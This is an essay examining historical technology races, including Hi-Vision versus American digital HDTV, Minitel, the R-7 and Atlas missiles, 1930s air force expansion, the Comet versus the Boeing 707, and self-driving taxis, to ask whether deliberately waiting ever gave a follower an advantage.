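The American advantage in reactors came from having started earlier on submarines, not from waiting. The United States supported the Shippingport reactor partly to catch up with Britain and stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In *History Suggests Treasury Control is Sometimes for the Best*, Kelsey recounts how a British Cabinet minister concluded in the mid-1970s that being first in a technological race does not guarantee commercial success. That was true of Britain, but if Britain had built nothing before 1965, it would have had no Magnox stations,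 which seem to have produced fairly cheap electricity, and would probably have ended up buying American reactors. Its best chance of a better result was to change designs in 1965, which required no pause.

### Japan's analogue high-definition television

Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, began work on a new television standard in the 1960s. Its system, Hi-Vision, had 1,125 lines, about twice as many as ordinary television. The picture needed far more bandwidth than an ordinary channel provided, so NHK developed an encoding method called MUSE. It compressed the signal from 20 to 8.1 megahertz so that one satellite channel could carry it, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *LSIs for analog high-definition television (MUSE system)*. Experimental broadcasts began in 1989, and the service expanded in 1991 and 1994.

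American broadcasters saw Japan's MUSE in Washington in January 1987, when it was the only working high-definition television system. The trade magazine TWICE describes patriotic alarm afterwards, because Japan had already taken much of the American market for cars and consumer electronics. That year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, set up an advisory committee to recommend a standard. The FCC planned to decide in the second quarter of 1993.

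Joseph Flaherty, a CBS executive who helped lead the committee's technical work, described the contest in *Digital television and HDTV in America* (1994), while it was still going on. He wrote that the committee had 13 proposals in 1989, all analogue. In 1990 the FCC made two decisions that ruled out the easier options. It chose full high definition over an improved version of existing television, and it required the signal to fit into a single 6 MHz channel, the same width as an ordinary American one.

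On 1 June 1990, four weeks before the deadline for entries, the American company General Instrument proposed an all-digital system. Digital compression cut the picture to about 20 million bits a second, which would take up 20 MHz if sent one bit at a time. The signal had two mirror-image halves, so engineers could halve the bandwidth by removing most of one. They could halve it again by sending each pair of bits as one of four signal levels. The resulting 5 MHz signal fits into the channel.

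By 1991 four of the five remaining systems were digital. The fifth was Narrow MUSE, a version of the Japanese system adapted to American channels. The committee dropped it in February 1993 because the digital systems had performed much better in tests, and three months later the remaining competitors agreed to combine their designs. The FCC adopted a digital standard at the end of 1996, and American stations began digital broadcasts in 1998.

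Most of the delay was planned from 1987, but it was not a strategy of waiting for digital television, which nobody had yet proposed. Lobbying also helped to start the process, because Motorola had led a campaign in 1985 to give unused television frequencies to two-way radios, and high-definition television gave broadcasters a reason to keep them. The government did not want to go slowly either. HDTV Magazine's *HDTV Origins* says that President George H. W. Bush responded to the Japanese and European challenge by ordering the FCC's chairman to get America into the lead. The government was also divided over policy. Physics Today (1991) reported that disagreements over high-definition television were an important factor in the departure of the head of the Pentagon's research agency.

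Still, the FCC did choose to wait for a better system. It could have approved an enhanced form of ordinary television in 1990, but its chairman said it did not expect to do so before deciding on full high definition. It also accepted delays as the digital systems developed, and by 1994 the process was about two and a half years behind schedule. The FCC's strict rules may have mattered as much as the extra time. TV Technology's *The American DTV PLATFORM* says that some engineers turned to digital transmission because they realised analogue signals would not meet the FCC's limits on interference. If the FCC had waited just as long but allowed wider channels, engineers would have been under less pressure to find a digital solution.

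The harm to Japan was smaller than it might seem. Japan launched digital high-definition satellite broadcasting in December 2000, two years after American stations went digital, and shut down its analogue service in 2007. *MUSE*, an account written while Japan was still the only country broadcasting high-definition television, reports a widespread belief that the analogue service had practically ruled out such a change. But it puts sales at only about 30,000 receivers and 100,000 converters, too few to do much to lock Japan in. The MUSE system might also have failed abroad without an American rival. Hackaday's *Japan's Forgotten Analog HDTV Standard Was Well Ahead Of Its Time* (2025) points out that it needed too much bandwidth for American channels and that European industry had no interest in a system based on 60 Hz.

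Flaherty wrote that the United States had gone "from last place to first place" in high-definition television. This was true of the standard's design, though he was judging a process he had helped to run. But the American television industry, whose decline had worried Washington, did not recover. In 1995 the South Korean company LG took control of Zenith, which had developed the transmission method in the American standard. Japanese and Korean companies later made most of the sets that Americans bought.

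### France's Minitel

Minitel was a form of videotex, which sent pages of text over a telephone line to a simple terminal. The British Post Office had opened a videotex service before France did, launching Prestel in 1979, but it never attracted 100,000 subscribers. The French telephone administration attracted its first users by giving terminals away, originally to replace the printed telephone directory. By the mid-1990s there were more than six million terminals. People used them to book trains, check bank accounts and exchange messages. The telephone company added the charges to their bills and passed on a share to each service's operator.

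In August 1997 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel was technologically limited and could hold back newer uses of information technology. This is plausible, because a household that could already bank by Minitel had less need to buy a computer, and a company that earned money for every minute of a call had little reason to move to the web, where charging was harder. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 14% of people in France used the internet in 2000, compared with 27% in Britain and 30% in Germany, where videotex had never caught on to the same extent.

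But the figure for Spain was also about 14%, and Spain had no network comparable to Minitel. Differences in income, computer ownership and the price of telephone calls could account for much of the gap. France also caught up, and by 2010 it had more fixed broadband connections per person than the United States.

Minitel may even have helped. The media scholars Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll argue that it was a lively market for private services, not the closed state system its critics describe. It gave French companies years of practice in selling online. Xavier Niel, who made his first fortune from Minitel services, went on to found Free, an internet provider whose cheap broadband put pressure on competitors' prices. But one entrepreneur is not much evidence, and rules that opened the former monopoly's telephone lines to competitors also helped lower prices. At most, the French case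 is evidence of a delay of several years, with Minitel as one of several possible causes.

### Did anyone gain by choosing to wait?

The five tests give these answers for the countries that were behind in each technology:

| Test | United States, behind Britain in nuclear power stations | United States, behind Japan in high-definition television | Britain and Germany, behind France in videotex |
|---|---|---|---|
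| Did it choose to be slow? | No, it was trying to catch up | Partly: the FCC held out for a better system, but the government wanted to win | No, their own services attracted few users |
| Was safety the reason? | No | No | No |
| Did the delay cause the gain? | No, the gain came from earlier work on submarines | Largely, along with strict technical rules | Unclear |
| Did it keep the capacity to catch up? | Yes, the navy was paying for reactor development | Yes, several laboratories kept building systems | Yes, the internet did not depend on videotex |
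| Did anything decisive happen meanwhile? | No, most orders for reactors were still to come | No, MUSE sold few sets and did not spread abroad | Possibly: the web arrived when they had little to replace |

High-definition television is the only case that comes close to showing that a deliberate delay can help. The FCC turned down an inferior option available in 1990, and the United States got a better standard as a result. But the United States was a follower with no lead to lose, and rival companies worked as fast as they could during the years the FCC put off its decision.

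## Did early leads in weapons leave states with worse weapons?

Starting late is riskier with weapons than with television standards, because war may come before a state catches up. Even so, the American and Soviet race to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the 1950s and the expansion of European air forces in the 1930s both seem to show that an early start can leave a state badly armed.

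### The Soviet R-7

An ICBM carries a nuclear warhead above the atmosphere and drops it on a target about 8,000 km away. The Soviet R-7 was the first to fly, crossing Siberia on 21 August 1957 after two failures, although its dummy warhead broke up about 10 km above the Kamchatka Peninsula. Six weeks later, another R-7 launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The first American ICBM, Atlas, failed in June and September and first flew successfully on 17 December.

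The R-7 was large because its designers expected it to carry a heavy bomb. In February 1953 they began studying a missile weighing up to 170 tonnes with a 3-tonne warhead, according to Missilery.info's *Intercontinental ballistic missile R-7 (8K71) / R-7A (8K74)*. That October Vyacheslav Malyshev, who oversaw the Soviet atomic project, raised the warhead to 5.5 tonnes to make room for a hydrogen bomb. The extra weight would have cut the planned missile's range to 5,500 km, too short to reach the United States, so the designers needed a bigger rocket. The finished R-7 weighed 280 tonnes with fuel, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile*.

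In *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, the historian Gainor (2011) blames the R-7 missile's size on the physicist Andrei Sakharov's incorrect estimate of the bomb's weight. By the time the R-7 flew, Soviet physicists had moved on to a different kind of hydrogen bomb, and a later version of the missile carried a lighter warhead.

The R-7's size made it a poor weapon. It needed a huge launch pad in the open, where an attack could easily destroy it. Preparing it for launch took two hours according to RussianSpaceWeb, or nearly a day according to Air Power Australia. The Soviet Union built only six pads, two at its test range in Kazakhstan and four at Plesetsk in northern Russia. It chose several other sites but never developed them, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Site 43 for Soyuz rockets in Plesetsk*.

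| | R-7 | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Government gave it priority | 1954 | 1954 |
| First test launch | 15 May 1957 | 11 June 1957 |
| First successful flight | 21 August 1957, but the warhead broke up | 17 December 1957 |
| Warhead planned in 1954 | 5.5 tonnes | 0.7 tonnes |
| Weight with fuel | 280 tonnes | About 115 tonnes |
| First missiles on duty | December 1959 | September 1959 |
| Launchers at the peak | 6 | About 130 |

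These dates make it hard to treat the United States as a late entrant. Both governments gave their missiles priority in the same year, and their first test launches were less than a month apart. The Soviet Union flew an ICBM first, but the United States had one ready for use three months before the Soviet Union did.

### Why Atlas was smaller

The United States could have started building long-range missiles sooner. In 1946 its air force hired the aircraft company Convair to build test rockets for one, but only three flew before the programme ended in 1949. After Sputnik, many historians blamed the delay on air force officers who preferred bombers. Gainor thinks the weakness of early atomic bombs and the difficulty of building the missiles mattered more.

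The two problems were connected. An early atomic bomb had to land close to its target, and the original requirement for Atlas was an accuracy of 1,500 feet after a flight of some 5,000 miles, which no guidance system of the time could achieve. The bombs were also heavy. General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the missile programme, estimated that an ICBM designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) and needed seven engines. That would have made it even bigger than the R-7.

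The hydrogen bomb, which President Truman had approved in 1950 over the objections of many scientists, solved both problems. The first test device exploded in November 1952 with more than 800 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but it weighed 82 tons. In March 1953 the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller told air force advisers that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could have the force of a million tons of TNT. A missile carrying such a powerful bomb could miss by a few miles and still destroy its target.

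A committee led by von Neumann then reported in February 1954 that an ICBM might need to carry only 1,500 pounds and land within two or three nautical miles of its target. On 19 March the air force ordered Atlas to go ahead, and bomb tests that spring proved that light hydrogen bombs would work.

The smaller American missile therefore had little to do with deliberate waiting. Before 1954 the government had other priorities and doubted that an ICBM would be much use, but it had no plan to let the Soviet Union go first. After 1954 it hurried. The air force developed, tested and built the missiles and their bases at the same time, and it ordered a second ICBM, Titan, in case Atlas failed. In 1955 President Eisenhower gave the ICBM the highest national priority. By 1958 more than 18,000 scientists, engineers and others were working on Atlas, along with 70,000 people in industry. The programme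 did slow in 1956 and 1957, but according to Space Force's *1st Generation Air Force Ballistic Missiles*, this was because the administration cut defence spending to balance the budget.

The Americans were ahead in bombs. They had already tested a type of hydrogen bomb that could be made small, and von Neumann knew enough about the next ones to predict their weight. When the Soviet Union fixed the size of the R-7, it had no proof that a light hydrogen bomb was possible. If it had waited for its test of a more advanced bomb in November 1955, it could probably have designed a smaller missile. But it would have lost about two years, and Sputnik would probably not have flown in 1957.

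### The decision to buy few early missiles

When the American government decided how many missiles to buy, it chose to wait for two newer models, Minuteman and Polaris. The earlier missiles, Atlas and Titan, burned liquid fuel that crews had to load just before launch. According to the National Park Service, loading could take up to two hours, and each missile had as many as 300,000 parts to maintain. Minuteman and Polaris would use solid fuel and could stand ready to fire. They would also be hard for an enemy to destroy, because Minuteman would sit in underground silos and Polaris in submarines.

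In February 1958 the U.S. Air Force proposed to stop at 90 Atlas and 110 Titan missiles and to have 400 Minutemen by the 1964 budget year. Its memorandum, *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958), cited the cost and complexity of Atlas and Titan as one reason and noted that an outside committee had recommended a force of 600 ICBMs. That April William Holaday, the Pentagon's director of guided missiles, advised the National Security Council to stay for the time being at the smaller approved force of 90 Atlases and 40 Titans (*Presentation to the NSC by Holaday*).

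Eisenhower had similar doubts about shorter-range missiles, which the Pentagon wanted to station in Europe. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 363d Meeting of the National Security Council* records his warning that the country might have to scrap some of them around 1960. He feared that buying aircraft and missiles that would soon be obsolete might cause unheard-of inflation. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that when it came to military power, "enough was enough". Eisenhower still approved increasing the number of these missiles from 120 to 180, though he would have preferred a cheaper programme.

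The solid-fuel missiles were a gamble. The chemist George Kistiakowsky, one of Eisenhower's science advisers, expected that they could not begin to replace the early missiles for at least five years. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, he wrote that 1965 was the earliest date for a solid-fuel ICBM without a crash programme, and that 1966 or 1967 was more realistic. He wanted the government to keep improving Titan in the meantime. In November 1958 the science adviser's office was still asking whether Minuteman was certain enough to rely on alone (State Department, *Selected Issues in the FY ’60 Defense Budget*, 1958).

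Some air force officers wanted to fill the gap with more Atlases. In early 1959, TIME reported a proposal to add 200 at a cost of about $2.5 billion, or $12.5 million each. Its supporters argued that Minuteman was still in its early stages and that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. General Curtis LeMay, the air force's vice chief of staff, was unimpressed and wanted the people who would use the ICBMs to tell him more were needed, not "the guy who's making them".

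The government built more early missiles than Holaday had recommended, but far fewer than the proposal would have added. By the end of 1962, the air force had 132 launchers for Atlas and 54 for the first version of Titan, according to the Space Force. The National Park Service's *ICBM Evolutions* gives 126 Atlas missiles. The air force retired both types by 1965.

The government greatly increased Minuteman's budget, and the missile entered service in October 1962, more than two years before the earliest date Kistiakowsky had given. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen, and its submarines could carry 656 Polaris missiles. Most of the 200 extra Atlases would have served for only three or four years.

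The United States chose to wait, and it ended up ahead. But its aim was to save money and get better weapons, not to improve safety. It also did not slow its research. It bought fewer of its existing missiles so that it could put more effort into the next ones, and its engineers and factories stayed busy throughout. The policy is good evidence for skipping a generation of weapons, but it provides little evidence about slowing the development of every generation.

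### Why the United States could afford to wait

The United States could already deliver nuclear weapons by bomber. In April 1958 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that he still had more faith in aircraft than in missiles. The Pentagon planned to have 150 bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes by that July, and 480 by mid-1961. A Soviet leader thinking of attacking before Minuteman was ready would have had to destroy those bombers first.

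The Soviet Union was also waiting for a better missile. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that it had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build few R-7s and press ahead with a smaller missile. Air force intelligence put the number of launchers at about 50, but the lower estimate was closer to the truth.

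Waiting turned out well for the United States partly because the Soviet Union made a similar choice. American officials did not know this when they decided to keep the number of Atlas and Titan missiles small. An earlier forecast, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, described two possible Soviet programmes that could have threatened American bomber bases at the start of 1961. If either had been real, the American decision might now look reckless.

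That choice weakened the Soviet Union for a few years, while it was between two generations of missile. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, it had a few dozen ICBMs that could reach the United States, compared with well over 150 American ones. Crews at Plesetsk put an R-7 with a nuclear warhead on its pad, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Many historians think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

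But the R-7 did not hold the Soviet Union back for long, and the American lead, at least in numbers of ICBMs, lasted less than a decade. The State Department records show that American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 205 to 235 ICBM launchers by mid-1964, almost all of them for newer missiles. By October 1972 it had an estimated 1,527, according to an intelligence report published by The Black Vault, while the United States had 1,054.

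The Soviet Union could abandon the oversized R-7 missile more easily than Britain could rebuild its railways. It had built only six launch pads, so it could switch to a new design without scrapping much. Limiting the R-7 kept the Soviet Union from getting locked into the design, just as limiting Atlas and Titan left the United States free to switch to Minuteman.

### What coming second cost the United States

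The Soviet Union announced its successful ICBM test in August 1957, but few people in the West took much notice. Sputnik, which used the same rocket, caused a political crisis in the United States. The American navy's first attempt to launch a satellite failed in December, and the army did not put one into orbit until 31 January 1958, four months after Sputnik.

Many Americans concluded that if the Soviet Union was ahead in space, it must also be ahead in missiles. According to the National Park Service, journalists and intelligence analysts predicted that by 1960 Soviet missiles would outnumber American ones by as much as 16 to one. Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy expected the Soviet Union to have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s.

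This supposed missile gap became a major issue in the 1960 presidential election. An intelligence official who worked on the subject recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that press reports credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of ICBM launchers. John F. Kennedy blamed Eisenhower's administration for the gap and won the election. A government that chooses to wait may know its position is sound and still be unable to convince voters, allies or rivals.

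The fear also led to more spending. According to the National Park Service, Eisenhower's administration increased the annual budget for space research more than twentyfold within six months of Sputnik. The air force recovered funding it had lost in earlier cuts, which probably helped it get Minuteman sooner. This makes the government's restraint in 1958 harder to judge, because the missiles it was waiting for arrived early partly due to the panic.

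The R-7 proved much more useful as a space launcher than as a weapon. A rocket that could lift a 5.5-tonne warhead could also launch large satellites. Versions of it sent the first probe to the Moon's surface in 1959 and the first person into orbit in 1961. Its descendants still carry Russian crews. Between the last flight of the Space Shuttle in 2011 and the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Dragon in 2020, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on one of these rockets. NTI's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome* notes that the Plesetsk launch pads were also reused for Soyuz space rockets.

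The Soviet Union's early choice produced the R-7, a poor missile but an excellent space rocket. Soviet planners intended neither result. Anyone who judged the R-7 only as a weapon in 1960 would have missed much of its long-run value.

### Air forces that expanded early

European governments faced a similar decision in the 1930s, when aircraft were changing even faster. In 1934 a typical new fighter was a biplane that flew at about 370 km/h. By 1939 the best fighters were monoplanes with retractable wheels and engines of about 1,000 horsepower, and they could reach 570 km/h. An air force that bought thousands of aircraft in 1934 had a large fleet, but it was outdated within a few years.

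| Country | Typical aircraft from its first expansion | When its main test came | Newer fighters by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Bloch 200 and Potez 540 bombers, under a 1934 plan for about 1,000 aircraft | May 1940 | 36 Dewoitine D.520s ready for combat, and many slower Morane-Saulnier 406s |
| Italy | More than 1,000 Fiat CR.32 biplane fighters | June 1940 | About 300 monoplane fighters, in a front-line force of about 1,800 aircraft |
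| Soviet Union | About 800 TB-3 heavy bombers and thousands of I-16 fighters | June 1941 | About a fifth of the fighters near the western border |
| Britain | A few hundred Gauntlet and Gladiator biplane fighters | Summer 1940 | Hurricanes and Spitfires in most fighter squadrons |

The early fleets were useful while they were new. Soviet I-16s were among the best fighters in the world when they reached the Spanish Civil War in 1936. Soviet military production nearly quadrupled between 1932 and 1937. According to Maiolo's *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order*, the performance of Soviet aircraft and tanks in Spain impressed intelligence analysts in western Europe. If a major war had broken out in 1936, the Soviet Union would have benefited from starting early.

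By the time Germany invaded in June 1941, the I-16 was more than 100 km/h slower than the best German fighters. The Soviet air force lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, but old aircraft were only part of the problem. Most of the losses were on the ground, where newer aircraft would have been just as vulnerable. Many commanders were inexperienced because Stalin had purged the officer corps, and pilots had had little time to train on the new Soviet fighters.

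Italy's case is also less clear than it seems. In 1939 its air force was still buying a new biplane, the Fiat CR.42, although it already had monoplanes. That was a bad decision, but Italy's early start did not force it. Italy also lacked powerful engines and had used up aircraft and money fighting in Ethiopia and Spain. Maiolo argues that these wars consumed resources that Italian planners had hoped to spend on building up industry.

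Germany shows that an early start need not end badly. It began to expand its air force in 1933 and also bought biplane fighters, but it replaced them with the Messerschmitt 109 from 1937. Germany spent enough to replace its aircraft quickly, with 11% of its national income going to its armed forces by 1936, while Italy could not afford to do the same. An early start seems to have done most harm to countries that could not pay for a second generation of weapons.

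### Britain's later orders

Britain began rearming later. From 1919 to 1932 its governments planned defence spending assuming there would be no major war for ten years. After they dropped this assumption, spending rose slowly at first, to £113.9 million in the 1934–35 budget year. It reached £262 million in 1937–38 and £382.5 million in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*.

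The Hurricane first flew in November 1935 and the Spitfire in March 1936. Both were monoplanes. In June 1936 the Air Ministry ordered 600 Hurricanes and 310 Spitfires. If Britain had bought a thousand fighters two years earlier, they would have been biplanes.

The slow start was partly deliberate. The Treasury feared that rearming too fast would overstrain the economy, which it expected to decide a long war. Until 1938 it limited what each service could buy and examined major purchases closely. But officials were protecting the country's finances and did not know that a much better fighter was coming. When one appeared, the Air Ministry ordered it within months. Britain gained from spending little before 1936 and from moving quickly afterwards.

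Buying later did not guarantee better aircraft either. The Fairey Battle, a light bomber, first flew five days after the Spitfire. It was too slow to escape German fighters, but Britain built more than 2,000, partly to keep its factories working. On 14 May 1940, Britain sent 71 bombers, most of them Battles, to attack German forces near Sedan in France, and lost 40.

The timing was also close. In September 1938, when Britain nearly went to war over Czechoslovakia, only six of its 26 home-defence fighter squadrons had the most modern aircraft. London had about a third of the anti-aircraft guns and searchlights that planners thought it needed. A year later, 26 of 39 squadrons had Hurricanes or Spitfires, and a chain of radar stations was working. Aircraft production in the first half of 1939 was nearly four times that of a year earlier.

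A war in 1938 might not have been a disaster for Britain. Germany was less prepared too, and it had no airfields in France from which fighters could escort bombers to London. But because Britain had started slowly, it would have had to fight before most of the Spitfires it had ordered were finished.

### When the war comes first

France had a similar plan but less time to carry it out. Its first expansion had filled its squadrons with slow bombers, and in March 1938 it adopted a new plan for more than 2,600 modern front-line aircraft. Its best new fighter, the Dewoitine D.520, first flew that October, nearly three years after the Hurricane. French factories had struggled to move from small-workshop methods to mass production, and the government had disrupted them further by nationalising much of the industry in 1936 and 1937.

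When Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, France had only 36 D.520s ready to fight. By the armistice six weeks later, its factories had built more than 400. Many new aircraft never reached the front because they lacked parts or trained crews. Aircraft were only one cause of France's defeat, as its army had also left a weak point in its line near Sedan. But another year would have given France a much stronger air force, just as the year after September 1938 gave Britain one.

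Waiting for a better weapon therefore helps a state only if war does not come first. Suppose a state can get a better weapon by waiting three years. If the chance of war is 10% a year, the state has a 27% chance of having to fight before the weapon arrives. If the chance of war is 30% a year, that rises to 66%. If fighting unprepared would do three times as much harm as the better weapon would do good, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of war over the three years is below 25%, or about 9% a year.

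A rival may attack because it can see that the other side is about to get stronger, but this calculation assumes that the risk of war doesn't depend on what either side does. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany must act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its rivals were rearming and its own weapons would become obsolete. An early start can thus leave a state with ageing weapons and a reason to use them soon, which makes waiting more dangerous for its neighbours.

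Better weapons may not prevent such an attack even if they arrive in time. Maiolo argues that Britain, France and the Soviet Union began to arm early enough and with enough resources, but that winning the arms race did not stop the war. While it waits, a state needs something that would already make an attacker's losses too high. The United States had its bombers in 1958. Britain in 1940 had the Channel as well as its new fighters, while France had to stop the German army on land.

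## Can an accident cost a fast mover its lead?

An early leader with a sound design can still lose its lead if the product fails in public. Slower rivals may learn from the failure, win the leader's customers, or both. The best-known examples are the first jet airliner and the first driverless taxis.

### The Comet

The British company de Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946. On 2 May 1952 the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It flew at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference about 50% greater than usual. The aircraft also had to be light to carry enough passengers over a useful distance. *Popular Mechanics* put Britain's lead in jet airliners at three to five years.

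In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. In January 1954 another broke up in good weather near Elba, killing 35. The airline BOAC stopped its Comet flights while de Havilland modified the aircraft to deal with every cause its engineers could think of, which did not include metal fatigue (the growth of cracks under repeated loads) in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and 16 days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The British government withdrew the Comet's certificate, and no airline carried passengers in one again until 1958.

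Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the fuselage burst at the corner of an escape hatch after about 3,060 cycles, including 1,230 real flights. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. De Havilland had expected a life of 10,000 flights, and its own test cabin had lasted for 16,000 cycles. But the company had earlier pumped that cabin up to twice the normal pressure, which made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets the company sold.

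Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that the Elba crack began at an opening for a radio aerial, although many accounts blame the Comet's square passenger windows.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) concluded that de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. British rules required a cabin to pass a test at 1.33 times its working pressure, and the company tested to twice the working pressure. Its chief structural engineer knew that the pressure test might have prolonged the cabin's life, but he thought the margin was large enough anyway.

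A modest delay would therefore probably not have saved the Comet. De Havilland finished its fatigue test in September 1953, four months before the Elba crash, but the result was wrong. If it had waited for that result before putting the Comet into service, it would have launched the same aircraft with more confidence. It needed to test a cabin it had not already strained, which British rules did not require until 1956.

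### Why the Boeing 707 won

The Comet 4, an improved version of the Comet, began the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, and Boeing's 707 followed 22 days later. De Havilland sold fewer than 80 Comet 4s. Boeing built about 1,000 707s, including a shorter version, and Douglas, a rival American company, built 556 of the similar DC-8.

The accidents helped the American companies partly because de Havilland lost orders. Three American airlines, including Pan American, had ordered a longer version of the Comet before the crashes. Pan American later bought 707s and DC-8s instead.

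Other manufacturers also learned about fatigue from the accidents. De Havilland published its findings and discussed them with foreign organisations, according to Aerossurance. The Comet was a "safe-life" design, in which each critical part had a fixed life before repair or replacement. The 707 was "fail-safe": if one part broke, others would carry the load, and the structure would stop cracks from spreading. De Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, recalled that people from Boeing and Douglas privately admitted the same thing would have happened to them.

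Boeing may not have needed the lesson, however. Its directors approved a prototype in April 1952, before the Comet had carried a paying passenger. The prototype left the factory nearly six weeks before the Comet cabin burst in the tank. Boeing's test pilot, Tex Johnston, wrote that the company's engineers had already chosen a thicker skin and added titanium strips to stop tears. Both pilots had reason to favour their employers, but the dates support Johnston's account of the prototype. The production 707 did not fly until December 1957, so Boeing still had time to use the findings in that aircraft.

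The 707 was also a much more useful aircraft. According to *The selling of the 707* (Vella, 1957), it could carry 124 first-class passengers more than 3,000 miles, while the first Comet carried about 40. Jets cost so much per mile that they had to be big to make money. EBSCO's *Boeing 707 Begins Commercial Service* notes that jet engines had doubled in power since the Comet, which made larger aircraft possible. Boeing would have had this advantage even if no Comet had crashed. BOAC trusted the redesigned Comet enough to order 19 in March 1955, but it agreed to buy 707s the next year.

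Boeing's military work helped too. The company had built about 1,400 B-47 jet bombers, and it used one prototype to develop both the 707 and a tanker for refuelling bombers in flight. Smithsonian magazine's *Seven Oh Seven* says that Boeing spent $16 million on the prototype before it had a customer. That was more than 11 times its average annual profit from 1946 to 1949, so it might not have taken the risk without the prospect of selling tankers. But Douglas's DC-8 sold about seven times as well as the Comet 4, even though Douglas sold no tanker version and had less experience with large jets. Size and better engines therefore probably mattered more than the tanker.

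Without the accidents, de Havilland would have had several more years with little competition. It might have used the time and money to design a bigger jet, but the Comet itself would probably still have lost to the 707. The British government gave up another chance in November 1955 when it cancelled the Vickers V-1000, a large jet transport whose prototype was well advanced.

Boeing tried to interest Pan American and other airlines in a jet in 1949 and at first could not afford to build a prototype alone, so it had not held back out of caution. Douglas's large jet, the DC-8, entered service about a year after the 707 and sold in smaller numbers.

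### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and the company had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking. The employee behind the wheel was looking at her phone.

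Arizona suspended Uber's tests, but in April 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investor SoftBank agreed to put $1 billion into the programme. In December 2020, after the pandemic had cut its income, Uber sold the programme to the start-up Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The accident set the programme back, but the cost of running it was probably a bigger reason for the sale.

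An accident did more damage to Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The company then stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. A prompt and complete account might have shortened the suspension.

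General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident had made both problems worse, because Cruise lost a year while Waymo kept growing.

### Did caution give Waymo its lead?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009, well before Uber or Cruise started working on self-driving cars. But it put its technology into use more slowly than it could have. In about 2013, Google had employees test a motorway driving system, then dropped it because they stopped watching the road. One fell asleep. Tesla released a similar system in 2015. Before leaving Google in 2016, the engineer Anthony Levandowski urged its co-founder Larry Page to put 1,000 self-driving cars on the road as soon as possible, and complained that some of the team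 seemed afraid to do it. Uber soon bought his new company.

Waymo still opens its service in stages. In Dallas, it admitted people from a waiting list in February and everyone in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It had not yet tested its cars without a driver on the city's freeways, the last step before taking passengers there. The first stage was shorter in San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo admitted some users at the start of September and everyone in mid-October, according to another post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

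By September 2026, Waymo served 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September, though nearly half the miles Waymo drove there were without a passenger. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

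Waymo's own researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more such cases after Waymo had updated the software, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026, but Waymo kept its service running.

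Alphabet's money is the main alternative explanation for Waymo's success. Ford and Volkswagen's self-driving company, Argo AI, had no accident like Uber's or Cruise's. They still closed it in October 2022 because they decided that a profitable service was too far away. So a good safety record is not enough without an owner willing to lose money for years. Money is not enough either, since General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up on it, two months after Alphabet led a $5.6 billion investment in Waymo in October 2024.

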